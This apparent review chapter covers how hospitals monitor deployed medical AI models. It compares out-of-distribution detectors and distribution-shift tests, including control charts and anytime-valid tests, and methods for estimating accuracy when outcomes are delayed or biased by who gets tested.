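In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, a normalizing flow, which is a type of density model, distinguished one intensive-care database from another with an AUC of 1.00. The same type of model, trained on patients first admitted to a cardiac unit, detected patients first admitted elsewhere with an AUC of 0.32, while an autoencoder reached 0.79.

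### Results on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 scores on 14 medical datasets. One network identified dividing cells in tumour tissue, another identified instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a third distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI. The table gives AUCs for the first two networks.

| Score | Tissue: new scanner | Tissue: near | Tissue: far | Surgery: smoke | Surgery: near | Surgery: far |
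| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The near tissue images show other types of cancer, some from dogs. The near surgical images show different instruments, and the far ones show bowel polyps and eye surgery.

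The output-based scores failed on the surgical videos because the network was often more confident about unfamiliar images. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in ordinary images and 94% in images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs.

Far cases were sometimes harder to detect than near ones. On the surgical videos, four of the five scores did worse on them. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also warns that even the most extreme inputs can be difficult for some detectors. Other detectors identify them well. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), the strongest method had an AUC of almost 1.00 for slides with a different kind of stain, and between 0.94 and 0.99 for brain, uterine and skin cancers in one set of tests.

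The many-layer Mahalanobis score clearly performed best in the table, but developers had set the weight of each layer using examples of OOD images, which a hospital can't do for a problem nobody has anticipated. The score seems to detect changes of scanner better than changes of disease. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, cancer type, scanner and laboratory all differed, but did much worse when only the cancer type differed. Its average for near cases therefore overstates how well it would detect an unseen disease on a hospital's usual scanner.

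On the brain scans, the nearest-neighbour and one-layer Mahalanobis scores had AUCs of at least 0.96 in every category, while those of the maximum softmax probability ranged from 0.37 to 0.78. Scores based on the network's output had done better on everyday photographs. A vendor that picks a detector based on its results on photographs may therefore pick a poor one for medicine.

### Results on patient records

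Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná tested 24 detectors on models that predict death in hospital, using two public intensive-care databases, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). For far cases, they trained on one database and used patients from the other as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For near cases, they split a single database, for instance by training on patients over 70 and using younger ones as OOD inputs.

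With one type of network, the Mahalanobis score detected patients from the other database with AUCs of 0.97 and 1.00. For younger patients, its AUCs were 0.52 and 0.55, and no other detector did much better. This is partly because many patients of 69 have much the same records as patients of 71, and no score can separate groups that overlap so much. But overlap doesn't explain all the failures, because the detectors also often missed values multiplied by 10, which are plainly abnormal in most cases.

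The choice of network also mattered. For a simple network trained on MIMIC-IV, the maximum softmax probability had an AUC of 0.13 on patients from eICU. For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the AUC was 0.66. But in a small artificial example, the transformer was still overconfident in some directions away from its training data.

### Why no score wins everywhere

Li and colleagues argue that neither the maximum softmax probability nor feature distance directly measures what a hospital wants to know, which is whether an input came from the same population as the training data. A low maximum softmax probability shows that the model doesn't strongly favor one known diagnosis, which can happen with an ordinary patient. Feature distance shows whether the model's internal representation of an input is unusual. They argue that adding an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty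 doesn't solve this problem.

In another test, keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of OOD photographs raised the Mahalanobis score's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked for one set made detection worse on others, so developers would have to know what kind of OOD input to expect before they could choose the right features.

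Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show how much the training task affects detection in fetal ultrasound in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They used almost 9,000 images of the fetal abdomen, brain, thigh bone and chest, and trained networks to do one of four tasks: identify the body part, the scanner model, the image format or the mother's body-mass-index group. For each task, they used eight uncertainty methods with five random starts each, for a total of 160 networks.

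Networks trained to identify scanners were the best at detecting images from another site and lower-quality images from African clinics. They had learned to recognise texture and noise, which differ between machines. Networks trained to identify body parts, the task clinicians need, were almost never the best at this, but they were by far the best at detecting unfamiliar views of the fetus from the original source. For unfamiliar views from the other site, the scanner networks were slightly better, probably because some of those images were also taken with different probes or settings.

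Detectors built for classification may not suit other tasks. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict cancer survival from CT scans. Changes in scanner settings notably reduced the models' performance, and standard detectors could fail to recognise the changed scans.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are separate tasks, and a score that works well for one can work poorly for the other. A model can correctly identify a large tumour on a scan from a machine absent from its training data, yet miss a faint tumour on a scan like those it was trained on.

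Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured both in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on skin images without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that had these artefacts. They also made a copy of each test image, covering the artefact with a patch from elsewhere in the same picture, and compared the predictions for the two versions to see whether the artefact had changed the diagnosis. The AUCs below are for one of their two network designs.

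| Score | Finds rulers | Finds errors, skin | Finds annotations | Finds errors, breast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of these four at finding artefacts, but on breast images it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other three were better at finding errors, but none did it well. There were only about 140 ordinary test images of skin and 55 of breast, so small differences between scores mean little.

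Anthony and Kamnitsas then used the scores to discard predictions. Filtering by softmax probability raised accuracy but hardly reduced the share of images with artefacts. Of the artefact images that passed, a larger share than before were classified correctly only because of the artefact. Such predictions could fail if the link between rulers and diagnoses changes. The Mahalanobis filter removed more artefact images but could leave predictions that were less accurate than the original set. Applying both filters gave more accurate predictions with fewer artefacts, but discarded more cases.

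The ultrasound study found the same mismatch. The scanner networks were better at detecting images from other sites, but their scores were worse than the body-part model's own uncertainty for deciding when that model should withhold an answer. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a detector by how well it detects OOD inputs if the aim is to monitor changes in the data, and by how well it withholds wrong answers if the aim is to refer cases to clinicians.

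An unfamiliar input can still be a useful warning that a model's prediction may be wrong. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied 10,693 patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within 30 days using data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital. They used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to measure how unusual each patient was. The model's prediction error rose as patients became more unusual at all five hospitals, and at one it rose sharply among the most unusual tenth.

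Part of that rise may reflect sicker patients rather than worse predictions. The team measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Even if every predicted probability matches the patient's true risk, the score is about 0.03 for patients with a 3% risk and 0.09 for those with a 10% risk.

Unfamiliar patients didn't account for every failure. At three hospitals, the model's extra error shrank or disappeared after the team reweighted the patients to resemble the training population. At another, much of the extra error remained, so the model was less reliable there even for patients who resembled those in the training data. An OOD detector would have flagged few of these patients.

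### How many flags are right

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of a hospital's 10,000 scans are OOD, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 95 of the 100 OOD scans and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Of the 590 flags, only 95, or 16%, are correct.

Most detectors do worse than this on near cases. In the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the one-layer Mahalanobis score missed about 51% of near cases on average and the maximum softmax probability missed 92%. At the same hospital, the Mahalanobis score would flag 544 scans, 49 correctly, while the softmax score would flag 503, 8 correctly.

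The detector would also leave most of the model's errors unflagged. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of ordinary scans and 30% of OOD ones, for a total of 1,020 errors. If the model is no more likely to be wrong on falsely flagged scans than on other ordinary scans, the better detector's 590 flags include about 78 errors. The other 942 errors are on unflagged scans, nearly all of them ordinary.

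How likely a flag is to be correct depends on the hospital's patients and equipment. If a new scanner makes 30% of the scans OOD, the same detector flags 3,200 scans, and 89% of those flags are correct. A sudden rise in flags can therefore be more informative than any single flag.

As with deferral, software can safely reject a knee X-ray sent to a chest model without asking anyone, but a flag is a much weaker reason to change the model. In the 1% example, if a program retrained the model on flagged scans to improve it on unfamiliar patients, 84% of those scans would be ordinary. A clinician would still need to supply the correct diagnoses.

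## Testing whether the patient population has changed

A hospital's patient population can change without any single patient looking unusual. Suppose an eye clinic that used to screen equal numbers of men and women starts to screen mostly women. Each new image still resembles many in the training data, so an OOD detector won't flag it. Detecting the change requires comparing groups of patients.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease on a collection of 130,486 retinal images. Its sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. A new mix of patients could therefore change how many cases the model misses, even if the training data included all of these groups.

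To detect a change in the patient mix, software compares a *window* of recent patients with a *reference set* of earlier ones. It measures how much the two samples differ, then calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same population. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, the software raises an alarm. Most of these tests don't need patient outcomes, so they can run from the first day.

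### Four ways to compare two groups

The simplest approach tests one input at a time. For a numerical input such as age, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of patients whose value is at most x. With 500 patients in each sample, a gap of 8.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. For example, the test raises an alarm if the share of patients under age 50 rises from 40% in the earlier sample to 49% in the recent one. With 4,000 patients in each sample, a gap of 3 points is enough.

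A record with 50 inputs needs 50 tests, one per input. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, software can divide the 5% by 50, which is called the *Bonferroni correction*. With 500 patients, this raises the required gap to 12.3 points. These tests show which input changed, which helps staff find a faulty sensor or a new laboratory unit, but they miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, if a hospital's diabetic patients used to be mostly old and are now mostly young, while the overall age distribution and the frequency of diabetes stay the same, none of these tests can detect the change.

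*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares all the inputs together. It uses a kernel κ(a, b), a measure of similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two patients become less alike:

MMD² = average κ(old, old′) + average κ(new, new′) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

If nothing has changed, patients are about as similar across the two groups as within them, and MMD is close to zero. To get a p-value, software pools the patients, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. MMD can detect changed combinations of inputs, but it doesn't identify which ones changed, and it loses power when there are many inputs. Developers therefore condense each image into a short list of features before testing, but the test can't detect any change that this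 step removes.

A *domain classifier* is a model that learns to tell old patients from new ones. Software trains it on half of each group and tests it on the other half. With 100 old and 100 new test patients, an accuracy above about 57% is significantly better than guessing. Staff can see what has changed by looking at the patients the classifier most confidently labels as new. But training needs many new patients, which delays the alarm.

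*Black-box shift detection* compares only the clinical model's outputs for the two groups. Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed it in 2018 for label shift, where the mix of outputs can change only if the proportion of sick patients changes. For example, a model that flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones flags 17% of all patients when 10% are sick, and 24% when 20% are. The method works even if the hospital can't inspect the model's internals. It misses any change that doesn't affect the outputs, such as a new disease whose scans get the same outputs as healthy ones.

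*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small photographs altered in many ways. The table gives the share of shifts each test detected at the 5% level.

| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-feature, on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD, on features from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
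| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Model outputs, one test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The output test did best, but not on label shift, the kind of change it was designed for. When the team created label shift by removing images of one class, the test detected 40% of cases with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000.

On the retinal images, the domain classifier performed best overall. With 500 images from each population for training and another 500 for testing, it detected every simulated shift in image quality and in the share of patients with other diseases. It was also the only method to detect a change in the proportion of men and women, but it needed 30,000 training images from each population to detect it 79% of the time. A clinic that takes 100 images a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000. A patient's sex is hard to see in a retinal image and may hardly affect a model's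 grading of eye disease, which would explain why the output test missed the change. By contrast, 150 images from each population were enough to detect a shift to images of worse quality than any in the reference set.

### Choosing the window and the reference

A longer window can detect smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill and dilutes recent changes. If a hospital's patients changed ten days ago, only a third of a 30-day window reflects the change.

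If the test compares current patients with the developer's training data, it may raise an alarm on the first day simply because this hospital differs from the developer's. A better reference is data from the local period when staff last checked the model's accuracy, because an alarm then means that the check may be out of date. Some monitors use a moving reference, comparing each month with a recent one. These can miss a slow change because no single step is large enough to be statistically significant, and they stop raising alarms once a change is present in both samples.

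A fixed reference avoids both problems, but a hospital that compares January's patients with July's will get an alarm every winter. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the value expected for the season and testing only the difference from it.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detectors on a real, abrupt change. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that identifies 14 findings. One detector applied MMD to features from an autoencoder, another applied it to the model's 14 outputs, and a third used both.

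To study the pandemic, the team compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. When lockdowns reduced the number of X-rays, they lengthened the period until they had 500. They plot the pandemic results for the combined detector, which detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUC hardly changed.

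The steady AUC doesn't prove that the model coped well with COVID-19. Software had extracted reference labels from radiologists' reports for 14 findings, which didn't include COVID-19. The AUC therefore measured how well the model recognised those findings, but not whether they were still an adequate set of categories.

Kore and colleagues also simulated milder changes by adding patients from one group to a sample of 4,000 images. The combined detector raised an alarm when they added 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed an increase of 30% for inpatients or patients over 65, and 40% for men. With samples of only 500 images, it failed to detect extra men at every level tested. The output detector alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. The team could not explain why some groups were easier to detect, and they warn that monitoring could work better for some patients than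 for others.

At 50 X-rays a day, a sample of 4,000 takes 80 days to collect. The smaller sample was enough to detect the change from COVID-19 because that change was drastic, but a hospital can't assume the next change will be as easy to detect.

### False alarms when a test runs every week

Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, but a hospital that monitors continuously has to. On stable data, a weekly test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the hospital should expect two or three.

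Dividing the 5% by 52 brings the yearly chance of a false alarm back to 5%. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then requires a gap about 44% larger, so a given gap needs about twice as many patients to become significant. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, say that this correction is too strict because it ignores the dependence between successive tests. The correction also uses up the whole 5% in the first year.

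Factories dealt with this problem long ago using *control charts*. A *Shewhart chart* plots a summary, such as patients' average age each week, and raises an alarm when the value is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies such limits to distances between image features. If the weekly values follow a bell curve and nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 weeks, and the chance of one within a year is 13%. Because the chart uses only the current week's value, it is slow to detect small changes, taking 44 weeks on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

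A *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) detects small shifts faster by adding up the deviations. Let z_t be the number of standard deviations by which week t differs from the usual level. As *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets out, the chart keeps one sum for increases and one for decreases:

C⁺_t = max(0, C⁺_(t−1) + z_t − k)

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_(t−1) − z_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. The constant k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, false alarms occur about once every 465 weeks, and the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 weeks on average, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts.

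These figures assume that the hospital knows the usual level and spread, and that the weeks are independent. If a high average age one week makes a high average more likely the next week, false alarms will be more common.

Charts can also allow for differences between patients. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) monitored two commercial chest X-ray products on past images from the British health service. For each finding, they estimated the probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output, they added log(2/(1 + p)) to the chart's running sum for each positive and log(1/(1 + p)) for each negative. When p is 10%, a positive adds 0.60 and a negative subtracts 0.10. When p is 50%, a positive adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising. *Risk-adjusted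 observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes similar scoring for monitoring surgeons' results.

Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 stable runs for each finding and set the limit so that about 5% of the runs gave a false alarm. Most outputs stayed stable, with a few alarms. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the 5% rate applies to each chart separately. With 20 independent charts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

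### Tests that remain valid at every look

A chart can raise a false alarm early even if the average time between false alarms is long. For example, a chart that raises a false alarm in week 1 half the time and in week 2,079 the other half averages 1,040 weeks, or 20 years. *Anytime-valid tests* give a stronger guarantee.

Some sequential tests work like a series of bets. Someone stakes £1 on the claim that the patient population has changed, at odds that are fair if it has not. Each week's data multiply the money by a factor L_t, which averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, so raising an alarm at £20 limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%, even if staff check the result every day.

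One way to construct the bets is to rank each new patient's score among the earlier ones, as in conformal prediction, and bet on the rank. Someone who bets on high ranks then makes money from a run of them. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) discusses this approach, which uses *conformal test martingales*. *WATCH* (2025) extends them so that the monitor adapts to mild covariate shifts but still raises an alarm for extreme ones.

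A lifetime guarantee has a cost. The money tends to shrink while nothing changes, so after several stable years it may take a long time to grow back and reveal a real change. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo describe a remedy, which in one version amounts to staking another £1 every week:

M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × L_t

If the monitor raises an alarm when M_t ≥ b, the average time to a false alarm is at least b weeks. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, explains that the chance of a false alarm within the first t weeks is also at most t/b. With b = 1,040, that chance is at most 5% in the first year, which rules out the chart described above. The monitor can respond to a change in year five, but the evidence has to reach 1,040 instead of 20. Over many years, a false alarm also becomes likely.

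### The argument for statistically valid monitoring

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Under its proposal, hospitals would first test whether the data have changed. If so, they would test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ. Staff would then look for the patients most affected, collect outcomes for them and recalibrate the model.

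There is a strong case for stating error rates, because a hospital can't interpret an alarm without knowing how often it would occur by chance. Setting τ in advance also makes the hospital choose a limit on acceptable decline before it has a reason to excuse a larger one.

The data test has no tolerance for small differences. It checks whether two populations are exactly the same, which is never true of patients from different years. With 100,000 patients in each sample, a gap of 0.6 percentage points in one input is statistically significant. A large hospital could get an alarm every time it runs the test, and each alarm would be statistically correct but useless.

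Testing performance only after a data alarm is riskier still, because if the data test misses a change, nobody checks performance. The proposal includes a test for concept drift, but that test needs outcomes, and a hospital with outcomes can measure performance directly. It would be safer to check performance on a fixed schedule and add checks after data alarms.

Dolin and colleagues reject conformal monitoring partly because patients from the same site or period resemble each other, which breaks exchangeability. But they recommend calculating p-values with random splits, which also rely on exchangeability. They assume that patients within each window are independent, and they list time dependence as future work.

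They also say little about repeated testing. They mention methods that control false alarms across many monitors, but most of the tests they list are for a single comparison. Running one of those weekly at the 5% level would again give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. They class control charts as heuristics, although the charts have known false-alarm rates under stated assumptions. Their formula for the lower CUSUM also has a sign error, which with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would cause a false alarm after about ten weeks of stable data.

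### Harmless alarms and undetected drift

A test can correctly detect a change that has no effect on the model's accuracy. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks only in directions that the output layer does not use, so the outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six versions of this experiment, while the same test on the outputs raised none.

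They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Measures based on the outputs predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while those based on features did no better than a simple average. However, a feature-based measure predicted losses in AUC most closely. The networks were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, and the alterations were artificial, so the exact rates may differ in hospitals.

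The feature test can also miss harmful changes. Badea and colleagues added constants to the outputs of two further networks, which made the probabilities less accurate. The output test detected the four largest of these six changes, and the feature test detected none.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging an alarm by having an expert label the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. Software could select the cases and request the labels without anyone's approval. But these are the most unusual cases, so the model may be less accurate on them than on new patients in general.

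This check can't help if no alarm occurs, and pure concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the mix of inputs doesn't, causes only the usual false alarms. A locked model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so the mix of outputs doesn't change either. If a new treatment halved every patient's risk of death without changing the mix of inputs, all the predicted risks would be twice as high as they should be, and neither a larger window nor a better test of inputs or outputs would reveal it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks the model's estimated error instead, but an estimate calculated only from inputs would miss this drift too. To detect it, the hospital needs data on its patients' actual outcomes.

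## Judging performance when outcomes are late, missing or changed by treatment

Comparing a model's predictions with patients' outcomes can reveal concept drift, but the outcomes may take months or years to arrive. Some patients never have the test that would settle their diagnosis, and others get treatment because of the prediction, and that treatment changes their outcome.

Counting outcomes as they arrive biases the evaluation, because some outcomes are known sooner than others. Ten days after discharge, a hospital knows that some patients have been readmitted, but it can't yet know whether any of the others will get through 30 days without returning. If it scored only the predictions with known outcomes, every patient it scored would be a readmission.

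### Estimates from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Among 1,000 scans with an average confidence of 92%, about 920 answers should be right, and software can calculate this without any confirmed diagnoses. Other measures, such as sensitivity, can be estimated the same way. Suppose a model flags 100 patients whose predicted risks average 60% and leaves 900 unflagged whose risks average 5%. If those risks are accurate, about 60 flagged and 45 unflagged patients have the disease, so sensitivity is about 60/105, or 57%.

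Estimates based on a model's own probabilities assume that the model is calibrated, which is what the hospital wants to check. Without outcomes, the best estimate of the number of deaths is the sum of the predicted risks. That sum is also the expected number of deaths, so the estimated observed-to-expected ratio is always exactly 1. By 2011, EuroSCORE was predicting more than twice as many deaths as occurred, but an estimate based on its own probabilities would have shown no error.

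Developers therefore correct the confidence scores first, using cases with known answers from the original hospital. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool with several such corrections. One is temperature scaling. Another subtracts the model's average overconfidence, so if it was 92% confident on average and 87% accurate on the old cases, every new score drops by five points. A third finds the confidence threshold that 87% of the old cases exceeded, to match the model's accuracy on them, and takes the share of new cases above that threshold as the estimated accuracy. MOVAL fits each correction separately for each predicted diagnosis, because networks tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones.

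The team tested these corrections on 190 artificial alterations of everyday photographs and on skin-lesion images from seven other institutions. Fitting the corrections separately for each diagnosis reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and the best single method was off by 2.9. Estimates of sensitivity were much worse, with an average error of 15 points even then. When the new images came only from the two rarest classes, the average error was still about 22 points.

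A correction fitted at one hospital helps at another only if confidence and accuracy are related in the same way at both. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns automated risk decisions in general, notes that this condition fails under concept drift, because a model can stay confident in predictions that have become wrong. Checking whether the correction still works requires new outcome data.

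The estimate also depends on guessing correctly why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces real values with zeros. The paper compares two ways of estimating the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The table gives the average error of each.

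| What changed | Reweighting old cases (assumes that people changed) | Optimal transport (assumes that only the records changed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records were faulty | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave an error of 0.06, lower than the error of either method. A hospital has the same difficulty when abnormal blood results become rarer, because its patients may be healthier or its link to the laboratory may be broken.

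Choosing between models may be easier than measuring how well one performs. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models in three transfers between hospitals without using diagnoses from the new hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, so only one neighbouring pair of models was in the wrong order. But even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough to use.

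### A pathology model at two new hospitals

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested whether input shift or confidence gives a better warning of declining performance. The model, PathGen-CLIP, compares a small image of tissue with a written description of tumour and one of normal tissue, then converts the similarities into probabilities. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied 33,560 reference images. Two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, supplied 34,904 and 85,054 images.

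The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured input shift relative to the ordinary variation between batches of reference images. They also calculated a confidence index, 2 × average |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of tumour. The index is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%.

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
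| --- | --- | --- |
| Input shift by MMD, relative to normal | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Input shift by Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The size of the input shift was a poor guide to how much the model's performance suffered. Both hospitals' images differed greatly from the reference images, but the model did slightly better at the hospital whose images were further from the reference by Mahalanobis distance. At both hospitals, the confidence index moved in the same direction as the AUC.

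The size of the change in confidence was still misleading. For a yes-or-no prediction, average confidence equals 0.5 plus half the index, so average confidence at the first hospital fell by less than three percentage points. A monitor that treated average confidence as accuracy would have shown a minor decline while the AUC dropped by 0.25.

The study is also small. Its 40 batches amount to only two tests, because batches from the same hospital mostly repeat the same comparison. In other settings, confidence has risen on images the model wasn't trained for, as it did when the surgical network was run on robotic operations on pigs. A fall in confidence is therefore a good reason for software to request a check of some slides, but steady confidence doesn't show that a check is unnecessary.

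### Correcting the estimate with a few known outcomes

Experts can often check a few hundred cases even when they can't check them all. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the checked cases with the unchecked ones. A second model, or sometimes the deployed model itself, supplies a provisional answer for every case. Comparing the deployed model's predictions with these answers gives an *imputed* error rate, and the checked cases show how far off that rate is.

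Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans and experts read 500 chosen at random. The imputed error is 8% over all the scans. In the checked sample, the imputed error is 9% and the true error is 12%, so imputation misses three percentage points. The corrected estimate is:

8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%

The checked scans alone would have given an estimate of 12%. But their imputed error is one percentage point higher than the overall figure, which suggests that the sample happened to contain scans that were harder than average, and the correction adjusts for this.

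The gain depends on how often the imputed and true errors occur on the same scans. Of the 500 checked scans, 60 have true errors and 45 have imputed errors. If 40 scans have both, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.0, about the same gain as doubling the number of expert readings. If only 10 have both, the standard error rises to about 1.9, and the hospital would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the provisional answers.

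In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce that risk by multiplying both imputed rates by a weight that the software sets from earlier data. A weight of 0 ignores the provisional answers, 1 uses them fully, and 0.5 would give 11.5% in the example. The software keeps a running average of the estimated error, with a lower confidence limit that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when that lower limit exceeds the sum of an upper limit on the original error rate and a tolerated increase.

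The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however bad the second model is. This guarantee requires true answers for some cases from the current period, and those cases must be representative of the rest.

One test used increasingly noisy photographs, with one checked and 15 unchecked images at each step. The true error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the checked images did so at about step 800. A monitor with no checked images raised no alarm during the test. In another test, a language model faced harder questions and the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only checked data at about step 530. The combined monitor's lead was modest in both tests, and the standard setting allowed a 25% chance of a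 false alarm. None of the tests used hospital patients.

The running average also responds slowly when a model that has worked well for years gets worse. Suppose the error rate has been 8% for 1,000 days and then doubles to 16%. If the limit is 10%, two points above the original rate, the average takes another 333 days to reach it. Restarting the monitor every few months would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

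### When the prediction decides who gets tested

Hospitals don't usually choose at random which patients get a definitive test. If a model flags 80 of 100 cancers and every flagged patient has a biopsy, doctors will confirm all 80. If only four of the 20 patients whose cancers it missed have a biopsy, the hospital will know of 84 cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 95%, when the true figure is 80%. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. The more closely doctors follow a model, the better this bias can make it look.

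*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the correction to cases where a patient's chance of being checked for the true answer depends on the patient's features. A checked patient who had a 20% chance of being checked should count for five similar patients, and one who had an 80% chance should count for 1.25. In the paper's simulations, every patient's chance was between 20% and 80%. Weighting can't help if unflagged patients never have a biopsy, because no checked patient represents them. A hospital can avoid this by having software select a small random share of unflagged cases for expert review. For scans this takes only a second reading, but an unneeded biopsy can cause harm, so people have to approve that kind of testing.

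### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

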